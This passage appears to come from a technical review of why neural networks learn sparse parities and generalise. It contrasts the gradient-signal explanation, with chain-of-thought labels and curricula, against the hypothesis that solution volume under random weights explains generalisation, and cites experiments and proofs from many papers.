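For n = 4 the signal is (4 - 8)/16 = -0.25, and for n = 100 its size is about 0.04. The unit's output at n = 100 is typically about 7 in size, so roughly 31,000 examples reduce the noise to the size of the signal. The signal shrinks only like 1/√n, even though the target contains all n inputs. With Gaussian weights, the signal shrinks exponentially with n.

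Abbe and colleagues measure this with the gradient alignment, which is the squared distance between the population gradient on the target and the population gradient on random labels, averaged over the starting weights. If the alignment is exponentially small, noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, under conditions that Gaussian starting weights satisfy. Unlike the query limit, this measure also applies to a single target.

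The positive result extends to parities that omit a fixed number a of the inputs. The required width rises from about n⁴ to n^(4+2⌈a/2⌉) ReLU units, where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. For the full parity, about n² units are enough if each unit's output is capped at 5.

In the proof for the correlation loss, only the output weights are trained, so the starting weights determine both the gradient and which functions the network can represent. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the signal. Abbe and colleagues also proved the positive result for the hinge loss with both layers trained. In that case, the starting weights do not restrict which functions the network can represent, so the signal is the better explanation.

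Setting most starting weights to zero helps with sparse parities, but Abbe and colleagues found that it does not help with the full parity, where there is no set of relevant inputs to search for. They leave open how much noise beyond the order of 1/n the ±1 weights can tolerate, though their partial results indicate that learning fails once the noise exceeds some constant.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

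We can split the parity into parts that each have a strong signal, instead of strengthening the signal of the whole parity. For eight relevant inputs, the training data could also contain labels for the four products z₁z₂, z₃z₄, z₅z₆ and z₇z₈, and for the two products z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₅z₆z₇z₈. With the final answer, this makes seven tasks, each of which is to multiply two values that are already available. For k relevant inputs, there are k - 1 such tasks.

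Language models can write out intermediate results like these before their answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer that learns to produce such a chain. Its attention mechanism computes a weighted average t of earlier values, and a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = -1 and φ(±1) = 1, turns this average into the next value. If the attention is split equally between z₁ and z₂, the average is ±1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ, so φ(t) equals z₁z₂.

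At the start, attention is spread evenly over m values, so t is close to zero and φ(t) is approximately -1 + c·t² for some constant c. The t² term contains the product of every pair of values. If we ignore the constraint that the attention weights sum to 1, increasing the weight on z₁ changes the output at the rate 2c·t·z₁. This rate has a correlation of 2c/m with the label z₁z₂, while the corresponding rate for a value outside the pair has a correlation of zero. On a single example the rate is typically 2c/√m in size, so averaging over only about m examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal.

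Suppose n = 32 and k = 16. Without intermediate labels, there are about 601 million candidate sets. Intermediate labels split the search into 15 tasks, each of which requires finding one pair among at most 46 values, or at most 1,035 possible pairs.

Kim and Suzuki proved that no such shortcut exists without intermediate labels when k is a fixed share of n. With polynomially many examples and steps, and slightly inaccurate gradients, the mean squared error stays close to 1, the error of a network that always outputs zero. This holds for any differentiable model whose gradients are not too large.

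However, intermediate labels change much more than just the gradient. They add information about S, although the final labels already identify S from few examples. The network also produces its answer in k - 1 steps instead of one, so it can do more computation. It must also get the intermediate values right, so a network that fits the final labels in some other way no longer counts as a solution.

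A theory based on the solutions themselves also predicts that intermediate labels help. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, studied an idealised learner that prefers small weights and flat solutions, ones whose loss rises slowly when the weights change. They constructed a transformer for a given target, then derived an upper bound on the error of any solution that fits the data, has smaller weights than the constructed transformer and is at least as flat. For the parity of a whole string, this bound grows linearly with the string's length if the network uses a chain of thought, and exponentially if it doesn't.

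Their argument does not involve the gradient signal, so the success of intermediate labels does not by itself show which explanation is right. The argument is also weaker than the hardness theorem, because a large upper bound on the error does not prove that the error is large. The bounds can be very loose. For a sum of ten two-input parities on 20 bits, the fully analytic bound becomes informative only at about two billion examples. Replacing one of its terms with a measured value reduces this to 8,192.

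### Withdrawing the steps again

One way to remove these confounding factors is to take away the intermediate steps after the network has learned them. If the network can then give the answer directly, it doesn't need the extra computation. Deng and colleagues introduced such a curriculum in 2024, and two papers from 2026 prove that it works for parities.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer with log₂ k layers. The training data initially contain all the intermediate values, and the first layer learns to multiply pairs of inputs. In the next stage, zeros replace these products in the data. The first layer now computes them internally, and the second layer learns to multiply them into products of four inputs. Each stage removes another level until only the inputs and the final label remain. For k = 16 this takes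 four stages, whereas removing the values one at a time would take 15.

Each stage needs one gradient step and polynomially many examples, and the finished network outputs the parity in a single pass. Kim and Suzuki prove that training on the final labels alone could not have found this solution efficiently. The last stage trains on those same labels, so the functions that fit the data are the same as in direct training. The earlier stages only move the weights to a point where the last gradient step has a detectable signal.

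The proof relies on a specially designed network whose function φ can already multiply two values. A restriction on the attention assigns each position to a level of the tree. After every step, the algorithm rounds the attention weights to whole numbers so errors do not build up. Gates control how much of its input each layer passes on unchanged. Without them, an untrained layer would average many random bits, get a value near zero and output nearly -1 everywhere, leaving the next layer with nothing to distinguish. But neither the gates nor the restriction reveals which inputs belong to S.

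Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer and sparse parities, removing the intermediate values one at a time. They also tested the method on tasks where a transformer reads a sequence of symbols and tracks a state, such as a running sum modulo a fixed number. As they removed more steps, accuracy fell on sequences drawn from a different distribution. Among networks with the same number of weights, wide ones learned to skip the steps more reliably than deep ones. This suggests that a network may replace the steps with a shortcut instead of carrying out each one in a separate layer. Removing the steps can therefore change which computation the network learns, even if its answers on the training distribution stay correct.

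### Learned steps and partly revealed solutions

A network can produce the intermediate values itself instead of getting them from the training data. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on parities that grow one bit at a time. In phase r of their theoretical version, only the first r bits vary and the rest are fixed at +1. When the network has learned a phase, its last internal representation becomes an extra input for the next phase. Since this representation already encodes the parity of the earlier bits, the network only has to multiply it by one new bit.

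They proved that, with probability at least ¼, a single large gradient step can direct 99% of the attention to this extra input. The proof assumes that the representation encodes the previous parity perfectly. In an experiment with 20 bits, ten of them relevant, a one-layer transformer kept nearly perfect accuracy through all 20 phases. With the same curriculum but no extra inputs, accuracy fell steadily as the parities grew, and without any curriculum it stayed at chance. The extra inputs also give the network more steps to compute, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the signal.

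The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where the model receives a reward for a correct answer instead of a label for each step. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by showing the model the beginning of a correct solution and asking it to finish. The method, AdaBack, reveals less of an example's solution once the model's average reward on that example reaches a threshold, and more if the reward is too low.

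One test of AdaBack uses a chain of 16 parities. At each step, the model writes one bit of its choice and then the parity of that bit, the next input bit and the previous parity. A model that guesses the parities gets the whole chain right once in 65,536 attempts on average, but when it is given all but the last step, it succeeds half the time. It also learns that changing its own bit changes the correct parity. This identifies one of the three relevant bits, leaving a parity of two bits to learn.

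Amani and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights, and 1,024 training examples. After ordinary training on complete solutions, standard reinforcement learning never raised the reward above the 0.1 given for a correctly formatted answer. AdaBack learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations. An earlier method, which also reveals partial solutions but doesn't adapt to the model's success, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

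AdaBack ends with the model solving the whole problem without hints, so the task and its accepted answers are the same as in standard reinforcement learning. The hints change how often the model receives a useful reward during training. On mathematics problems, AdaBack also helped models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, but it gave no benefit when earlier training had already covered most of the problem types.

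## Solution volume as a rival explanation, and its tests

Curricula, intermediate labels and repeated batches can determine whether SGD learns a target at all. Networks usually fit ordinary images or text without such help, but it is puzzling that they also do well on new examples, since they have enough weights to fit almost any labels. The volume hypothesis attributes their success on new examples to the parameter-function map and gives SGD only a minor role.

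### Random weights favour simple functions

According to Pakman and colleagues, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis showed in 2019 that the solution volumes of different functions vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the function gets harder to describe. If we draw random weights and keep only those that fit the training data, the surviving functions keep their relative probabilities, so the simple ones dominate. When the true rule is simple, these simple functions tend to be right on new examples.

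Solution volume explains trained networks only if SGD picks functions at about the same rates as random draws. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared these rates in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They did this a million times from different starting weights and identified each resulting function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible functions. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each function.

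The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's rates under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random weights. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible functions makes three errors or fewer, so both methods find accurate functions far more often than a uniform random choice would. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimisers, for pictures of clothing and for film reviews, and the agreement became closer with more training data. They conclude that SGD is not the main reason networks generalise.

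This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it is indirect. Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the rates for random weights with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A Gaussian process is a kernel method, and kernel methods need about n³ examples to learn the three-term staircase, which SGD can learn from about n. The agreement on images therefore cannot extend to every target. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. A function's rate then depends mostly on how often a method misclassifies each image, so any two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same images would produce similar rates.

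### Few examples, many draws

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that Guess and Check generalises if the target's volume is large enough given the amount of data. Let p be the probability that random weights compute the target exactly. The target always fits the training data, so Guess and Check stops after at most 1/p draws on average. Its result is therefore one of roughly 1/p functions, all drawn independently of the data.

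A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits N random examples with a probability below e^(-εN). Among 1/p candidates, we therefore expect fewer than e^(-εN)/p bad functions that fit, and this number becomes small once N exceeds log(1/p)/ε. In the precise version, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 - δ if

N > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

If p is one in a million, about 250 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, but Guess and Check may need a million draws. If p is one in a trillion, the examples needed rise only to about 390, while the draws can reach a trillion.

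The size of p depends on how many weights the target leaves free. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. A network with 50 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and no biases has 51,000 weights. If three hidden units can compute the target, the network computes it whenever three of its units have the right weights and the other 997 have output weights of zero. These conditions fix 1,150 weights and leave the other 49,850 free.

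With Q = 16, p is therefore at least 16⁻¹¹⁵⁰, whereas a function that required a particular value for every weight would have a probability of about 16⁻⁵¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound guarantees an error below 10% from about 32,000 examples. If the bound depended on all the weights, it would require about 44 times as many. But it only guarantees that the average number of draws will not exceed about 10¹³⁸⁵.

The bound thus concerns identification rather than search. SGD fits networks of this size easily, so it does not work like Guess and Check. On small sparse parities, its training time grows like a power of n, while random draws would take exponentially long. For the volume hypothesis to hold, SGD must still end up with the kind of solution that random draws would have produced.

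Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of the bias towards simplicity, not a fundamental explanation. Whether a function generalises depends on the target as well as the network, so a network cannot by itself give more volume to functions that generalise. It can only give more volume to simple functions, which generalise when the target is simple too.

### Many small regions or one large one

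Suppose the bad solutions occupy one region of weight space and the good ones occupy a million regions, each a thousandth of the size. Random weights are then a thousand times more likely to give a good solution than a bad one, even though each good region is much smaller than the bad one. The original hypothesis is about the total volume of each kind of solution, but many experiments measure only the region around one trained network.

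How often SGD reaches a solution depends on the share of starting weights from which training leads there. This volume can differ from the volume of the solution region itself, since SGD can reach a small region from far away and may rarely enter a large one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) discusses how closely the two volumes have to match. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, training draws weights with a probability that depends only on their starting distribution and the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent moves faster in steep directions than in flat ones and so doesn't spread evenly within a region. They find it more plausible that the probability of ending up in a region is proportional to the region's total volume.

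### Random draws against trained networks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly by training networks without gradients, using methods such as Guess and Check. With few training examples, these methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD, which suggested that the choice of optimiser matters little.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to the starting weights. They used each method to train 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. When the weights were drawn uniformly between -1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. With smaller, properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

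The scale does not affect Guess and Check because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive constant does not change which class has the larger output. It does affect SGD, because the logistic loss depends on the size of the outputs. If the correct class is ahead by m, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for m = 20. With large starting weights, the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. Training effectively stops there, with some images still close to the boundary between the classes.

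Peleg and Hein also took networks found by Guess and Check and trained them further with SGD. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on new images improved in almost all cases. In this setting, then, most of the volume that fits the data generalises only moderately, and SGD reaches a small part of it that generalises much better.

However, the setting is extreme. Guessing each label at random fits 32 examples about once in four billion attempts, and Peleg and Hein could not go beyond 32. The bound by Buzaglo and colleagues guarantees good results from random draws only when there are enough examples for the target's complexity, so poor results from 16 images do not contradict it.

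To study larger training sets, researchers have to estimate volumes without waiting for randomly drawn weights to fit the data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, did this for a small network that separates points on two-dimensional spirals. Among weights that fit the training data, the most volume was at very high test accuracy, especially in deeper networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the method to four tasks, using algorithms that physicists developed for simulating molecules. At low training loss, the most common solutions usually did at least as well as those from SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

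Related work suggests that random sampling can also avoid the long delay before generalisation in grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training, which gets stuck in solutions that fit only the training data, to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass. An optimiser based on volume sampling removed the delay. If the comparison is right, the optimiser matters in these cases, but gradient descent does worse than random sampling would.

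### Counting binary networks

Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets, did not. Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of data explains the difference. They tested this on convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or -1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible networks. They aimed to estimate the density of states, the number of these networks with each combination of training and test accuracy.

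They used Wang-Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time. If g is the current estimate of how many networks have a given pair of accuracies, the walk accepts a move with probability

min(1, g(old pair) / g(new pair)).

After every step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return to that pair. Common pairs receive more visits at first, so their estimates grow faster. When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates have the right ratios. If one pair describes a thousand times as many networks as another, its estimate must be a thousand times larger to cancel the difference. The algorithm then repeats the process with a smaller factor to refine the estimates.

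This lets the walk measure networks so rare that random draws would never produce them. The longest run still took 645 hours. To keep the calculation manageable, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks that made at most five errors on the training set and whose test accuracy fell within a limited range around the most common value.

The table below shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training examples, and the average test accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and both datasets have ten classes.

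| Data and network | 30 examples: random / gradient | 300 examples: random / gradient | 600 examples: random / gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
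| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base model on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 percentage points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600. The other gaps also shrink overall, although the deeper network's gap on MNIST rises again between 300 and 600 examples. That network's accuracy after gradient descent varied by several points between runs, so the rise may be noise. With more data, the solutions that fit also varied less in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture gradually becomes the main influence as the training set grows.

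The results support the weaker conclusion that volume accounts for much of the accuracy at 600 examples, where guessing would give 10%, but that gradient descent still makes better use of the data. Accuracy gaps have to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so errors are worth comparing too. On MNIST, random solutions of the base model made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In all six rows, gradient descent with 300 examples did better than random solutions with 600.

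The advantage doesn't seem to come from the randomness of SGD. On MNIST, training on the full set at every step did better on average than training on small batches for every network and training set size.

The amount of data may be only part of why Yang and colleagues got a different result. They looked at solutions with low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues accepted every network that classified the training images correctly. Unless its outputs are large, a network must separate the classes clearly to reach a low loss, which would exclude many of the poorer solutions.

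Binary weights may matter as well. A weight that must be +1 or -1 cannot be zero, so a network can't switch off a spare unit the way the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues requires. It could still cancel one unit with another, but that fixes more weights. Binary networks might therefore favour simple functions less strongly than ordinary ones. Gradient descent also needs a workaround, because weights with only two values can't change by small amounts. Pakman and colleagues used a method that updates continuous weights but rounds them to +1 or -1 to compute the output. The results are good evidence about these networks, but the same gaps may not occur with continuous weights.

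### Width and depth pull in opposite directions

Matrix factorisation gave Alexander and colleagues a setting simple enough for proofs. The network's weights form several matrices, whose product is the matrix it has learned. The network is trained on partial information about a target matrix and has to recover the rest. Its width is the size of the product's inner dimensions, and its depth is the number of matrices.

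Suppose the target is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 2 in the top row, 3 at the bottom left, and an unknown last entry. Any value fits the three known entries, but only 6 gives the matrix rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other.

Each entry in a product of two random matrices with inner dimension k is a sum of k products of random weights. With suitable scaling, the central limit theorem makes the entries approach independent Gaussian variables as k grows. In that limit, three entries give no information about the fourth, so Guess and Check can't predict it better than chance. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to build up the strongest pattern in the data first, which favours low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues proved that solutions from Guess and Check get worse with width, down to the level of chance, while gradient descent can still generalise. They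 describe this as the first canonical case in which Guess and Check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. Every random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many matrices compounds these differences until one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. Most random draws that fit the three known entries therefore have a fourth entry close to 6. Alexander and colleagues proved that solutions from Guess and Check improve with depth, and their experiments showed the same contrast between width and depth. Their theory also covers some networks with nonlinear activations.

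Whether depth helps depends on the target, because a bias towards rank one would hurt if the missing entry were 0. This may be why experiments on images disagree about depth. Peleg and Hein found that random solutions got worse in deeper networks, and Pakman and colleagues found that depth had mixed effects.

The result on width can be reconciled with the guarantee for random solutions from Buzaglo and colleagues. Their bound depends only weakly on width, but it still grows with the number of units because each spare unit needs a zero weight. With a million hidden units instead of 1,000, the earlier example would require about 28 million examples for an error below 10%, so for a fixed training set the guarantee becomes useless as the width grows. With Gaussian weights, an exact zero has probability zero, so the counting argument doesn't apply in the same form. Wider networks' random solutions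 performed about the same in tests by Peleg and Hein and slightly better in tests by Pakman and colleagues, though neither came close to the infinite width of the theorem.

### Measuring the volume around one solution

Estimating the volume of all solutions is infeasible for large networks, but one can estimate the volume around a single trained network. Scherlis and Belrose define a neighbourhood of the trained weights as all the points they can reach by moving in a straight line, in any direction, before the network's outputs differ too much from the original ones. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution fall inside this neighbourhood.

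The basic estimate averages rⁿ over random directions, where r is the distance to the edge and n here is the number of weights. With a million weights, a direction whose distance is 1% greater counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few rare directions can therefore contain almost all the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often along directions in which the outputs change slowly, using information that the Adam optimiser already collects. They still do not know how close the result is to the true volume.

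Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. This number is hard to interpret by itself, but comparisons between networks can be informative. They trained one image classifier normally and trained another to also do badly on a separate set of images. The second ended with a smaller local volume, as the hypothesis predicts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports similar results for networks trained on additional images with wrong labels. Even adding mislabeled images equal to only about 3% of the original training set made the local volume noticeably smaller.

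With more correctly labelled data, the relationship between volume and generalisation reverses. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on 60 MNIST images, which reach about 67.5% accuracy on new images, with networks trained on all 60,000, which reach 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but the better networks have much smaller local volumes when volume is measured using the loss on those images. This supports the idea that training tends to find large regions, which would explain why training on 60 images never finds the better solutions. But it contradicts the idea that larger regions generalise better. Additional data help because they shrink the large regions that generalise poorly faster than the small ones that generalise well.

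Results on modular arithmetic fit the hypothesis less well. On arithmetic modulo 97, training sometimes ended in smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. During grokking, training moved into steadily smaller regions while test accuracy was still flat, so local volume behaved like a progress measure. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that there may be enough of these small regions for their total volume to be large, but the experiments did not count them. Without a count, local volumes can neither confirm nor refute a hypothesis about total volume.

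EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, tested whether local volume could predict which networks learn modular addition. They varied the number of layers, the activation function and the size of the starting weights. Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother version of it, had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks generalised. Volume at the end of training did not correlate well with learning either. At the start of training, deeper networks and those with larger weights did not have smaller volumes, although earlier work had suggested that such networks compute more complex functions.

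These measurements don't account for how training reaches a region. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, which would almost directly give the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Comparing this volume with the volume of the solutions would test the hypothesis much more directly, but measuring the starting volume requires knowing where SGD goes from each starting point.

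## Which solution training reaches when several fit

Sparse parities are useful for comparing the volume hypothesis with the gradient signal, because we can calculate how many examples are needed to identify a parity and estimate how many SGD needs to find it. In online training, only the parity fits, so volume can't affect which function a successful run ends with. The gradient signal determines whether and when SGD finds the parity.

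Many functions can fit a fixed training set, and a network drawn at random from those that fit could generalise from far fewer examples than online SGD needs. Take a parity of six out of 100 inputs and a network of 1,000 ReLU units with biases, in which each weight takes one of 16 values. Six units and a constant can compute the parity if the 16 values include the small whole numbers used in the formula. A random network then computes the parity whenever 1,607 weights have the right values. Of these, 612 belong to the six units, one is the constant, and 994 are the output weights of the other units, which must be zero. A random network therefore computes the parity with probability at least 16⁻¹⁶⁰⁷. By the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, about 45,000 examples are enough for an error below 10%, although Guess and Check might need 10¹⁹³⁵ draws to find a network that fits them. Under the leap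 conjecture, online SGD would need about 100⁵, or ten billion, examples.

This advantage requires that the parity's probability isn't too small. That condition holds here because a weight can be exactly zero, which switches off a spare unit. Infinitely wide networks with Gaussian weights behave like a kernel method, which needs on the order of n⁶, or 10¹², examples for this parity. So sampling by volume can need far fewer examples than online SGD or a hundred times more, depending on the distribution of the weights.

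### Vaintrob's argument from parity

In *The subset parity learning problem* (2025), Vaintrob uses parity to argue against the view that SGD works like a Bayesian sampler, which draws weights according to their starting distribution and the loss. Here S is a random subset of the n inputs, usually containing about half of them. A small network can compute the parity, and Gaussian elimination can find S from about 2n examples, but SGD on ordinary networks of polynomial size does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps. Vaintrob attributes this to the lack of simpler functions that reduce the loss on the way to the parity, which SGD needs but a sampler of near-optimal networks wouldn't.

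Vaintrob calls the proof "handwavy" and states its claim too broadly. The proof is meant to show that no architecture or batch size allows parities to be learned, but Abbe and Sandon's specially built network learns them when trained on one example at a time. For ordinary networks, the limits on learning with noisy gradients support the conclusion much better.

Vaintrob draws more cautious conclusions about language models. Their solutions would probably not be optimal in the Bayesian sense if training involved problems like parities of many inputs, but it isn't obvious that training does involve them. Even if it does, the easier skills a model learns on the way to such problems might also be part of the optimal solution. Vaintrob also thinks it reasonable to make little distinction between SGD and Bayesian sampling within one region of weight space, or for simple behaviours.

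Defenders of the volume hypothesis can reply that volume may predict the same failure. With N examples, a kernel method captures on average at most a fraction N/2ⁿ of a parity on an arbitrary subset. For n = 100 and a million examples, that is less than 10⁻²⁴. Random draws from an infinitely wide network that fit the examples would therefore do no better than chance on new ones. Vaintrob's argument counts against the volume hypothesis only if the network's starting distribution gives the parity enough volume, and the essay doesn't estimate that volume.

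Another reply is that training might approach the sampling distribution but take too long to reach it. The failure would then come from a lack of time rather than from training favouring a different solution. But this reply weakens the volume hypothesis as an account of actual training, because training has to stop in practice.

### Sampling parities with noisy gradients

Results on noisy training show how far apart the number of examples and the amount of computation can be. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, studied very wide networks with one hidden layer. Their method is gradient descent with weight decay and Gaussian noise added to every weight at each step. The output is an average over units, so the loss is a convex function of how the weights are distributed over the units. In the limit of infinite width, training therefore reaches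 the lowest value of

loss + λ · (divergence from a Gaussian).

The divergence measures how far the distribution of the units' weights is from a Gaussian, and λ sets the strength of the noise and the weight decay. This penalty resembles a preference for volume, because randomly drawn units are very unlikely to have a distribution far from the Gaussian.

Suzuki and colleagues proved that some distribution computes a parity of k inputs with a divergence of at most a constant times k(log k)²n. Because this grows only linearly with n, few examples are needed. With N examples, the error is at most on the order of n/N. Once N is on the order of n² or more, a second upper bound on the error falls exponentially with √N/n. The power of n in both bounds is independent of k, whereas for a kernel method it depends on k.

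The theorem requires a lot of computation, because the width and number of steps both grow exponentially with n. If the width grew as eⁿ, a parity on 100 inputs would take about 10⁴³ units. These are upper bounds, so noisy training might not need this much. *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning* (Nitanda et al., 2023) showed that fewer examples and less width are enough when the inputs vary most along the relevant directions.

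In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct volume test on parity. They trained a network of 512 ReLU units on a parity of four out of 35 inputs, again with weight decay and added noise. They used 10 to 10,000 training examples and up to 7.5 million steps, each on the full training set. If the steps are small enough and training runs long enough, this procedure samples whole networks from the Bayesian distribution, and at low noise nearly all the sampled networks fit the data.

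At low noise, the network learned the parity abruptly at between 100 and 1,000 examples. Only nine of its 512 units then correlated strongly with the target. The same theory at infinite width predicted only gradual improvement. This supports the claim that sampling from a network of finite width can find a parity from few examples. The leap conjecture gives about 43,000 examples for online SGD, but the comparison favors the sampler because it reuses its examples, while online SGD uses each one once. Some of Edelman and colleagues' wide networks, which also reused examples, needed only 2,000 examples to learn a parity of four out of 100 inputs.

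It is also uncertain whether 7.5 million steps were enough to reach the Bayesian distribution. Göring and colleagues attribute the sharp improvement to units that start slightly better aligned with the target. These units receive larger updates during training, and as they learn, they leave less error for the other units to learn from. A simpler theory that replaced the interactions between units with an average predicted when learning would start, but greatly underestimated the improvement afterwards. To match the measured curves, Göring and colleagues let the theory adjust the variance of the weights separately for each input. The network's own starting distribution has no such adjustable variances, so the match doesn't show that training had come to sample from the Bayesian distribution.

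### Inputs that never appear in training

To see which function training prefers, we can leave part of the input space out of the data and look at what the network computes there. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₂ is +1 in every training example. Then x₁ fits just as well as x₁x₂, and so does any mixture

(1 - α)x₁ + αx₁x₂.

When x₂ is -1, this mixture equals (1 - 2α)x₁, while the correct answer is -x₁. The network is therefore wrong on every unseen input if α = 0 and right on all of them if α = 1. More training data of the same kind can't change which solution training favors.

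In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that networks tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. More exactly, this function minimizes the sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on. In the example, it is x₁, with α = 0.

The gradient can explain why the network fits the label almost entirely with x₁. The label equals x₁ on the training data, so the weight on x₁ grows from the start. A hidden unit with small weights has a coefficient on x₁ proportional to w₁ and a coefficient on x₁x₂ proportional to w₁w₂, which is much smaller because w₂ is small.

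Volume gives the same answer. If random weights are about 1/√n in size, the mean squared coefficient of a unit is about 1/n on x₁ and 1/n² on x₁x₂. In an infinitely wide random network, the two coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with variances in this ratio. Among draws that fit the data they must add up to 1, and the average α is then

(1/n²) / (1/n + 1/n²) = 1/(n + 1),

ignoring constants. That is 0.06 for n = 15 and 0.01 for n = 100. Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent also approaches the lowest-degree solution for large n when the hidden weights stay random and only the output weights train. In that model, terms of higher degree need larger output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest ones.

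The activation z² doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. A unit with bias b has coefficients 2w₁b on x₁ and 2w₁w₂ on x₁x₂. If b and w₂ have the same starting distribution, random initialisation favours neither term. Gradient descent also favours neither, because x₂ is always 1 in training, so b and w₂ receive identical gradients.

In their main experiments, Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on every 15-bit string outside a held-out set. One target was x₁x₂, and the held-out strings were those with x₁ = x₂ = -1. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data is x₁ + x₂ - 1, which equals -3 on the held-out strings, where the target is +1. The transformers learned a function very close to this lowest-degree fit.

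Another target was the sum of all products of three neighbouring inputs around a circle. Training left out every case in which the first three inputs are all -1. The lowest-degree function that fits the remaining cases replaces only one of the 15 products, which breaks the symmetry. The transformers learned this function, although the symmetric target has a shorter description. If volume decides which function training reaches, this is evidence against the idea that a function's volume depends only on the length of its description. It is not evidence against volume as the explanation, because random networks may also favour low degree over symmetry.

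The same preference explains why a network trained on short problems can fail on longer ones. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and the training inputs contain at most one -1. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ - 2 fits them all, but gives -3 instead of +1 when two inputs are -1. Abbe and colleagues used such wrong solutions as steps in a curriculum that gradually allows more -1s. A fully connected network learned the parity of all 30 inputs with this curriculum, but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

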